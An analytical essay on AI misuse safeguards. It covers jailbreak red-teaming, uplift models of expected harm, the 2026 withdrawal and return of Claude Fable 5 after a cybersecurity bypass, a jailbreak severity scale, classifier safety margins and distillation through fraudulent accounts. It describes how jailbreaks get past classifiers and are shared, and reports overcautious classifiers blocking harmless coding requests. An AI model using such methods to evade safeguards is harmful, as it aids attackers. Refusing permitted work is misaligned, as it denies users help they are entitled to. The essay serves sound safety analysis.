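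Testers would get little done if they kept losing their accounts, so the developer lets them continue after an offence that would have led to a ban, and adds the time a misuser would need to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the developer's identity checks. Experts adjust the result for methods that would be illegal to test.

The hypothetical developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests before the next update, whereas Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice has other work to do and can use only a few answers a day. During the tests, the developer therefore also patches after every three answered requests. Clymer and colleagues describe this as cautious, but it makes the safeguards look stronger than they are if misusers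 would benefit from asking more than three questions a day.

The testers also need a reason to try hard. Contractors earn a bonus for getting requests answered, hold no shares in the developer, and lose their place if they do much worse than their colleagues. Members of the public can take part through a bug bounty. All testers see their scores, which makes their task easier than a misuser's.

### From jailbreaking time to expected harm

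The developer next estimates how many people the extra work would put off. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the expected damage from a successful one, and *p*(*t*) the chance that someone who spends time *t* on an attempt succeeds. People differ in how long they are willing to spend, and *f*(*t*) describes how those times are distributed. The expected damage per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

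The developer calculates this once for a world without its assistant, using the success curve *p*ₙₒₙₑ, and once for the assistant with safeguards, using *p*ₚₒₛₜ. The difference is the uplift, or the harm that the assistant adds:

*U* = *aD* ∫ [*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*t*) − *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*)] *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The printed formula for the risk without an assistant uses *p*ₚᵣₑ, the curve for an assistant without safeguards, but according to the definitions it should use *p*ₙₒₙₑ. Calculating uplift with the printed formula would give a negative result whenever the safeguards slowed people down.

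Experts estimate *p*ₙₒₙₑ, and they base *p*ₚᵣₑ on tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. The red team's results then give *p*ₚₒₛₜ. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards. Getting round the safeguards for those requests adds *E*(*r*) days. The novice gets the same help as before, only later, so

*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*).

For example, 60 requests at 2 a day take 30 days. If evasion adds 90 days, the novice needs 120 days for the same chance of success.

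To see how this affects the risk, suppose 100 people a year start an attempt, and anyone who completes the preparation has a 1% chance of succeeding. Preparation takes 300 days without an assistant. The numbers of people who would persist are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Days of preparation | People who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 300 | 2 | 0.02 |
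| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 120 | 15 | 0.15 |

Three-quarters of the people who would have spent 30 days give up before day 120, although the safeguards do not make anyone's request impossible here. The assistant still adds 0.13 successes per year, or about one every eight years. If each success caused $1 billion of damage, the uplift would be $130 million a year, and the developer would compare that figure with its threshold.

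### When all the safeguards fail at once

The same model can estimate how quickly risk would rise after a universal jailbreak appeared. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which novices start attempts at random times, spread evenly over the whole period. At a chosen moment a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on the assistant helps everyone as if it had no safeguards.

People who have already started keep their progress. In the example above, someone halfway through the 120 days has 30 answers and would have needed another 60 days to get the remaining 30. After the jailbreak, those take 15 days.

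Averaged over many simulated deployments, the risk climbed after the jailbreak and then levelled off at a higher rate. It took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that responded within one month would have acted in time, even though the jailbreak defeated every safeguard.

The three months came from example settings, and readers can change them on an accompanying website. Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, so the result says nothing about how long a real developer would have. Other settings could give a week or a year. The simulation is useful because it turns the question of how fast to respond into a comparison:

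time to notice + time to respond < time until the risk crosses the threshold.

With the example settings, a developer that needs one month to respond has two months to notice the problem. In the claims, that month starts when the developer identifies the rising risk, but in a footnote it also includes the time taken to notice the problem. The difference matters if a jailbreak spreads among misusers for ten weeks before the developer hears of it, because a month counted from then ends after the risk has crossed the threshold.

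A jailbreak known to only one novice is less of a problem for this argument than it was for Anthropic's. The threshold limits expected harm across all attempts, and in the example one person with full access adds at most 0.01 expected successes, while a public jailbreak that went unfixed could raise the total from 0.15 to 0.60 a year. The developer can therefore tolerate a few private jailbreaks among novices, provided it is right to worry only about novices.

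### The power to cut off access

The developer in this argument does not have to patch a jailbreak within the month, because it can restrict access if every attempted fix fails. Unlike Anthropic's estimate, the argument still holds if misusers find a new jailbreak the day after every patch, since the developer can keep the risk down by withdrawing the assistant.

The developer would have to recognise when patching was no longer enough. Suppose that a jailbreak works for 25 days before a patch stops it, and another appears 25 days later. A novice who needs 60 answers and asks two questions a day gets 50 before the patch, waits, and gets the last ten by day 55. Each patch arrives within a month, but the novice finishes in less than half of the 120 days that the safeguards were supposed to take. Continuous testing should reveal this, because the time spent getting round safeguards has dropped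 from 90 days to 25. The developer would then need a stronger safeguard before restoring access, or tight limits on who can use the assistant.

In a 2023 scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a company's filters fail against new attacks, and its staff cannot patch the holes fast enough. The staff consider keeping access for approved customers but decide that attackers could hijack those accounts, so they remove the model entirely. They restore service only after retraining their detection systems and testing the fix.

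It is less certain whether a real company would do this. A shutdown can break customers' products and drive those customers to competitors, and in some industries the disruption could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on them. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that customers rely on, and suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be needed.

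Existing procedures are a weak basis for such a promise. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to control AI models in use, looked for documented procedures for limiting, suspending and ending access, including complete shutdown in a catastrophe. It found four vendors with partial procedures. Amazon's and OpenAI's procedures for retiring models give customers notice and time to switch models, which is sensible for an outdated product but too slow for an emergency.

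Governments can also force a developer to withdraw a model, as the US government did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that officials can order the withdrawal of a commercially hosted model at any time and without notice. A safety case that relies on withdrawal would be more convincing if the developer had practised it, arranged substitutes for essential customers and named the person who can order it. Clymer and colleagues recommend response drills before release.

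Withdrawing one assistant prevents less misuse if misusers can switch to another company's model, although the assistant also adds less risk in that case. *AI Security Leaderboard* argues that preventing misuse requires strong protection on all frontier models.

### If a jailbreak brings a rush of attempts

Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts per year is fixed, that attempts are spread evenly over time, and that a new jailbreak does not change their number or timing. These assumptions are reasonable for accidents, since people do not start using a product because they have heard of a new fault in it, but misusers may start using one because they have heard of a new jailbreak.

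Suppose ten people a month start an attempt once a universal jailbreak appears. Each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in their first month, 0.2% in their second, 0.3% in their third and 0.4% in their fourth. The developer's threshold is 0.1 expected successes a month. The table compares this steady rate with two cases in which extra people start on the day the jailbreak appears. It leaves out attempts that were already under way.

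| Month after the jailbreak | Ten starts a month | 50 extra people on the first day | 100 extra people on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

With steady attempts, the risk stays below the threshold for three months. With 50 extra people, it stays below for only one month, so a developer that needs a month to respond would have to notice the jailbreak on the day it appeared. With 100 extra people, the risk exceeds the threshold in the first month. People's skill and working speed are the same in all three cases.

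Attackers have rushed to use newly released methods before. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes how a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked powerful hacking tools from the US National Security Agency in April 2017. Within two months, attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging computer worms so far. Two attacks are too few to estimate how much a jailbreak would raise *a*, but they are a good reason not to treat *a* as fixed.

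*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) allows the number of attempts to vary. It models nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates how AI would affect the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. It defines "volume uplift" as the number of attackers times the attempts per attacker with AI, divided by the same product without AI. It also notes that better odds of success may attract people who would not have tried before.

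If the safeguarded assistant tripled the number of attempts, expected successes with its help would rise from 0.15 to 0.45 a year, and the uplift from 0.13 to 0.43. Safeguards that looked strong enough with a fixed *a* might then miss the threshold by a wide margin.

The estimates are tentative. Murray and colleagues consulted human experts on only one of the nine attacks and used language models to imitate experts for the rest. Their results generally indicate more attacks with AI, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a change in risk. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about chances of success. Murray and colleagues gave little attention to how defenders would respond, whereas Clymer and colleagues modelled the developer's response and kept the attackers' numbers fixed. A model of adaptive misuse would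 have to include both the defenders' response and changes in the attackers' numbers.

### Jailbreaks that one person finds for everyone

Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent. The expected total is the sum of the attempts' expected results whether or not they are independent, but sharing a jailbreak changes those expected results. If one person spends 90 days finding a universal jailbreak and posts it, the next person may need only a few minutes to get round the safeguards.

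The red team is meant to catch jailbreaks that become public. Testers may search the internet and black markets throughout the deployment, so their evasion times should drop once a jailbreak is public. The safety case also requires the average tester to be more competent than the average novice, but this is weak evidence about who will find a universal jailbreak first.

Suppose 20 testers and 10,000 outsiders are trying to break the safeguards, and one outsider in 1,000 could find a universal jailbreak within a month. About ten outsiders would then have that ability. If each tester were ten times as likely as an outsider to have it, the chance that the red team included even one such person would still be only 18%. The developer could therefore learn of the jailbreak from an outsider even if its testers were more skilled on average.

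The people who find and publish a jailbreak need not be misusers or novices. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that outside researchers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. It argues that developers need effective ways for outside researchers to report jailbreaks. A bug bounty also helps, because it brings some of those 10,000 outsiders into the red team.

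### Answers collected before the deadline

The one-month limit also depends on how long a misuser needs the assistant. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. They also assume that novices ask at a fixed daily rate and gain little from asking more. As with Anthropic's estimate, one can object that a misuser could ask everything at once.

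If the misuser gets answers to all 60 requests on the first day, and those answers are enough to complete the project, withdrawing the assistant on day 30 does not stop the project, even if the practical work takes another six months. The response therefore has to come while the misuser still needs access, and that need may end long before any harm occurs.

Experiments could show how much a project depends on continued access. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks modelling a reverse genetics workflow, a way of making viruses from genetic material. Each novice could work for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

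The trial compared people who had language models with people who had only the internet. To test the safety case, researchers could add a group that had a model for one day and another that lost it after a month. If the one-day group did nearly as well as people who had a model throughout, a one-month response would give little protection. If the group that lost access after a month fell far behind, that would be good evidence that withdrawing access can interrupt a project. Researchers would have to use harmless tasks of similar difficulty, as far as they could find them.

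### Harm within days or hours

Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if it takes more than two weeks. They say a one-month response would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause great harm in a few days, and they leave such cases as an open problem.

An attacker may need weeks of help from an AI assistant to build a computer worm, for example, so a developer could still interrupt the work. Cutting off the assistant after the worm is released would not stop the worm from spreading. WannaCry stopped after seven hours only because it contained an accidental kill switch. GovAI estimates that the worst versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could plausibly have caused about $100 billion of damage.

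AI may shorten the preparation. GovAI says the main obstacle is developing exploits that work against widely used software and spread without anyone clicking on anything. It asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop such exploits. Under that scenario, their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The experts disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would best reduce the risk.

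Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that the average time to exploit a software vulnerability had fallen to minus seven days, which means that attackers typically exploited a flaw a week before a patch was available. This figure covers ordinary software rather than AI safeguards, but it suggests that a developer should not count on a month between the discovery of a cyber jailbreak and its use.

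A single deadline for every jailbreak is therefore hard to defend. In 2026, Anthropic proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that could help set different deadlines. Two of its four measures concern how quickly a jailbreak could become a real problem: how easily attackers can obtain it, and how much effort they need to turn it into a working attack. The other two cover how much ability the jailbreak adds and how many tasks it works on. Anthropic can raise a jailbreak's rating if no fix is likely soon. A developer could allow weeks to respond to a jailbreak with a low rating, and withdraw access within hours for one with the highest rating.

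Even that would be too late if the misuser needed only one answer. For such harms, the developer would have to limit access to trusted users before release or show that its safeguards would hold. Society can also reduce the damage in other ways, and Clymer and colleagues model this as a smaller *D* or a lower chance of success. If better backups halved the damage from a worm, they would halve its contribution to the expected harm, however quickly it spread.

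## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from all users, three days after releasing it. The US government had ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals after learning that researchers had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an improved classifier. Clymer and colleagues' safety case relies on withdrawal as a last resort. Anthropic did withdraw a leading model within days, but on the government's orders and over a jailbreak it considered minor.

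### From release to return

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5, which was released to everyone, has classifiers that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answers flagged requests instead, and the user gets a notice. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

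Before release, participants in an outside bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. One of Anthropic's partners sent the model single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief testing period. Anthropic disclosed this at launch and said it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them so slow and costly to develop that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

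Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, then reported a bypass. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

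On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The withdrawal closed the bypass on Fable 5 about three days after release. If Anthropic had kept the model running until the improved classifier was in place on 1 July, the bypass could have stayed open for 22 days.

### How serious the bypass was

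The government objected to Anthropic's conduct as well as to the jailbreak. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior administration official accused the company of not taking seriously enough a request to fix the problem. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. Officials in the White House and the Commerce and Treasury departments felt Anthropic could have avoided the export-control order by engaging more.

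A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source said the company had never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagreed about whether chief executive Dario Amodei had been reachable that day.

They also gave very different accounts of what the bypass could do. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, described a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all of them already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the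 vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

These comparisons are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were of little use to an attacker, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have done. The researchers used code with published flaws or flaws they had planted themselves, which weaker models can often find. A stronger test would use the bypass on code whose flaws only Mythos 5 had been able to find. If Fable 5 also found them, the government's account would be closer to the truth. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the department that issued the order, tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were extremely strong.

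Anthropic's broader objection was that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every company. Every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so a rule that covered all models would have this effect. But a government could apply the rule only to models that would be dangerous without safeguards. Anthropic had kept the earlier Mythos Preview from the public because it did not yet have strong enough safeguards. Its case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended on safeguards much more than the case for a weaker model would. Even under this narrower rule, Fable 5 might never have stayed on the market for long, since Anthropic expected people to keep finding jailbreaks.

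Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted them to do so under a law with a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, doubted the government's motives, citing its hostility towards Anthropic and its willingness to weaken other export controls.

### Katie Moussouris's assessment

Anthropic privately gave Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who had created the first bug bounty programmes at Microsoft and the Pentagon. The researchers had obtained corrected code and, after several manual steps, scripts for testing the corrections, which is work defenders do every day. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to remove it would only make the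 model worse for defence. Kahn (2026) reports that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

Moussouris describes the scripts as tests of the fixes, whereas Anthropic describes one output as showing how to exploit a flaw. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a script that tests a fix often has to attempt the attack the fix should stop. An attacker can run the same script against someone who hasn't installed the fix.

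Her assessment carries weight because she had read the paper and has long experience handling vulnerabilities. She was also campaigning against the order, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had seen the evidence. Other security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. She acknowledged that they had not yet read the paper, so their letter is better evidence of how much defenders wanted the models than of how dangerous the bypass was.

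### What the withdrawal cost

Fable 5, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, was unavailable to its users for 19 days. They could still use Opus 4.8, but a company that had built a product around Fable 5's ability to work on long tasks might not have found the older model good enough.

The members of Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5, which they were using to secure important software, for at least two weeks. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order. They argued that the order was taking tools away from defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its GLM-5.2 model. If customers did switch to GLM-5.2, some misuse may have moved from a system Anthropic could monitor to one it could not.

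Repeated withdrawals would soon make the model unavailable for much of the time. Suppose that after each return someone needed 40 days to find the next bypass, and that each bypass led to three days of exposure followed by 19 days of withdrawal. The model would be exposed only 5% of the time but unavailable 31% of the time. If Anthropic instead left the model running and took 22 days to patch each bypass, it would be exposed 35% of the time. Patching within five days would reduce that to 11%, and customers would keep access in both cases. For a narrow jailbreak that gives attackers little, a quick patch is clearly the better choice. For a universal jailbreak of a model as capable as Mythos 5, even three days of exposure might be too many.

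Anthropic could have limited the disruption if it had been able to check its users' nationality. The order applied to foreign nationals, but the company also cut off Americans because it could not tell them apart. Similarly, a developer that wants to keep hospitals or power companies connected during an emergency has to verify them beforehand.

The episode also led Anthropic to promise designated government agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and new safeguards to test independently. Officials should have better information the next time someone reports a bypass. But the order may have made some researchers more reluctant to report one, especially if their work depends on the model. If so, developers would take longer to notice jailbreaks.

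### What the improved classifier fixed

Anthropic trained the improved classifier specifically to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, the model may still give some information, but not enough to help an attacker.

The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, already a common complaint about Fable 5. SC Media quotes an IBM security researcher who said at launch that the model refused even to read a blog post loosely connected to cybersecurity. Another security specialist found that a request to write secure code set off the safeguards.

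When the classifier blocks a request, the request goes to the older model Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but it may still give the user much the same answer. This fits Anthropic's aim of withholding only the abilities that make Fable 5 unusually dangerous. The 99% figure measures how often Fable 5 doesn't answer, and users may fail to get help less often than that.

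The figure also does not measure how well the classifier would handle a different family of attacks. Sangfor's updates did little against such attacks. Anthropic's classifier may generalise better because it targets a behaviour as well as a form of words, but a test on the reported technique cannot show whether it does.

Other testers had already found more ways past Fable 5's safeguards. The security company 0DIN ran its collection of known jailbreaks against three Claude models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of the jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. That means 92% fewer worked on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.7. The figure of 11 is a minimum because the withdrawal cut the testing short. Testing known jailbreaks also does not measure how many new ones people would find.

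Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used an automated system to attack Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of jailbreak. The system made hundreds of thousands of attempts covering 7,826 harmful aims, and three other models checked each apparent success. Franco concluded that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". The harmful aims covered ten kinds of harm, so a successful attack did not necessarily get past the cybersecurity classifiers.

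Anthropic made this distinction before the withdrawal, when it rejected another researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. It told SecurityWeek that the researcher had only persuaded the model to keep talking after refusing, and that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give real help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. By that standard, many of the jailbreaks that testers count may be harmless. But a misuser can combine one method that overcomes the model's reluctance with another that gets past the classifier.

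### The safety margin

Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, in addition to dangerous ones. Because of this extra band of blocked requests, which Anthropic calls the safety margin, a jailbreak could succeed without giving access to anything dangerous.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, and harmful requests normally score above 80. If it blocks everything above 75, a misuser only has to disguise a harmful request enough to lower its score by about 5 points. If it blocks everything above 40, the disguise has to lower the score by at least 40 points, so harmful requests would still be blocked if it lowered their scores by only 20. But if 2% of harmless programming requests score above 75 and 12% score above 40, the lower threshold also blocks six times as many of them.

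Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as developing exploits, which security professionals also do in authorised tests. They should allow clearly benign work, such as debugging. The fourth category, low-risk use, falls between high-risk and benign use and includes finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these low-risk requests but still blocks a large fraction of them as part of the margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

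Anthropic held that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June had reached only this margin or slightly beyond it. It classed Amazon's bypass as a borderline case involving routine defensive work. The government had some reason to disagree, because the bypass had produced one exploit demonstration and Anthropic itself classifies exploit development as high-risk. The dispute was therefore partly about whether to judge a failure by the kind of request that got through or by how much the answer added to what attackers could already do.

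A wide margin helps detect-and-revert because, if someone reports a jailbreak that reaches only the margin, the developer can fix it before anybody extends it to harmful requests. This works well when a researcher finds the jailbreak, but a misuser can quietly keep improving it. A jailbreak may also reach the most dangerous requests on its first use, as a universal jailbreak would.

### Thirty days of records

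Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It introduced this rule at launch and acknowledged that it hurt its dealings with customers. Anthropic says it uses the data only for safety-related purposes, logs any access by staff, and deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

Once the company learns of a jailbreak, it can search the records for earlier uses of it. When the order arrived on 12 June, the company still had all the traffic since release, so it could check whether anyone else had used Amazon's technique. It can also use the records to detect an attack spread across many requests that each look innocent.

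The records are less useful against a private jailbreak that has worked for a long time. If a misuser starts using one on day 1 and Anthropic discovers it on day 60, the company has lost the first half of the evidence. A misuser who collected all the necessary answers in the first week would no longer appear in the records. Keeping data longer would help, but it would further reduce customers' privacy.

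### A scale for deciding how fast to respond

The argument over Amazon's report had no agreed standard to settle it. Anthropic therefore began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale soon after Fable 5's return. The scale rates a jailbreak on four measures:

| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
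| Capability gain | Attackers can get the same result from existing tools | The answers match an expert's work or greatly speed it up |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

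The sum of the scores determines the jailbreak's level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if no fix is likely soon, if the jailbreak can be combined with others, or if it has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

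On Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would be CJS-0, because weaker models could produce the same results. An official who believed it unlocked all of Mythos 5's abilities would give it high scores for both capability gain and breadth. The scale could not have resolved this disagreement, but it would have shown both sides what they needed to test.

A jailbreak's rating can fall even if nobody fixes it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find this flaw before anyone else would have been serious, but finding it now adds nothing because every security scanner already detects it.

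This comparison with existing tools makes sense for a flaw that defenders have had years to correct. It is less reassuring when those tools are other companies' poorly protected models. If five models could all help with the same attack, each developer could rate a jailbreak of its own model as adding nothing, so none would have an urgent reason to fix it and attackers would still have all five models to use.

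Discoverability raises a similar problem for private jailbreaks. A technique that takes months of specialist work gets the lowest score. This is reasonable for predicting how far the technique will spread, but a low score does not mean that a skilled attacker who has already done the work is less dangerous.

Anthropic intends to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond, but the draft sets no number of days for any level. For the most severe jailbreaks, the company promises to begin preliminary measures immediately after it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, so serious harm would have begun before the response did. Confirmation can also be slow. In June, Anthropic, the government and Amazon spent about two weeks reviewing one report. A deadline that started when the report arrived would be stricter than one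 that started after such a review.

To shorten the first stage, Anthropic created a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Comparing the severity of each confirmed jailbreak with the time between its report and its fix would show whether Anthropic does respond faster to the serious ones.

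### Loosening the safeguards from July to November

After Fable 5 returned, many users thought it had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal software blog, reports that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, and that an outside benchmark test soon showed the model itself was unchanged. The classifier was a safeguard against misuse, but for these users it had much the same effect as an accidental fault, and they noticed it in the same way.

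Defenders were also unhappy. In July Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that hindered people trying to find and fix bugs. She argued that the bugs would still be there for attackers to find.

Anthropic gradually relaxed the restrictions. It narrowed the safety margin of its biology classifier and reported that the classifier would block far fewer harmless requests than at launch. On 1 September, less than three months after the government's order, it released Fable 5.1, a more capable model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), all users can use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. This kind of help was most of what Amazon's bypass had obtained from Fable 5, and it no longer required a jailbreak.

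The change supports Moussouris's view that the behaviour was too useful to defenders to suppress. It does not show that the government was wrong to worry about the technique in June, before anyone had finished examining it. Anthropic also kept its other cybersecurity restrictions. Because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, the company chose a wide safety margin while it continued to improve the classifiers.

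Anthropic said Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It defines a false positive as a block that the classifier was not intended to make, so the count may leave out some harmless requests that fall within the margin. paddo reports that the cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the tasks did not involve cybersecurity. paddo also reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack ran on the older model that takes over blocked requests. If so, the weakest part of the system was that older model, which Anthropic had provided to make false positives less annoying.

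The system card also says that Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. Critical is the top level of the CJS scale, so this does not rule out jailbreaks at lower levels, including high. The finding also depends on who tested the model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong) reports that AISI, which had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

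Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. Both can be true if the classifiers have become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. To test this, researchers could give the old and new classifiers the same harmful requests and let skilled attackers revise any that were blocked.

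Anthropic has also begun to rely more on verifying who its users are. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes expanded programmes through which organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Verification lets defenders do work that the classifiers would otherwise block, without weakening the safeguards for everyone else. It also gives misusers a reason to pose as defenders or take over verified accounts.

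## Banned accounts that return: the campaigns to copy Claude

A ban removes the user but leaves the model unchanged. This works well against a person who has only one way to get access. In 2026, however, Anthropic was trying to keep out companies with money, engineers and access to thousands of accounts. It accused several Chinese AI developers of secretly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, and some of them continued after Anthropic had publicly named them.

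### What distillation is

Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an openly published case in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used another company's model. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A team that has saved an answer can reuse it without querying the stronger model again.

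OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distillation lets a competitor acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. It also argues that the resulting model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that distillation undermines US export controls on advanced chips, which Anthropic supports. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so developers there have to disguise their location to use it.

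Most of the requests look harmless on their own. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The companies are therefore not misusers in the same sense as someone who wants help with a weapon, and people disagree about how much harm they did. But they adapted when Anthropic blocked them, and Anthropic counted their requests, so the campaigns are useful evidence about what bans can achieve.

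### Twenty-four thousand accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax.

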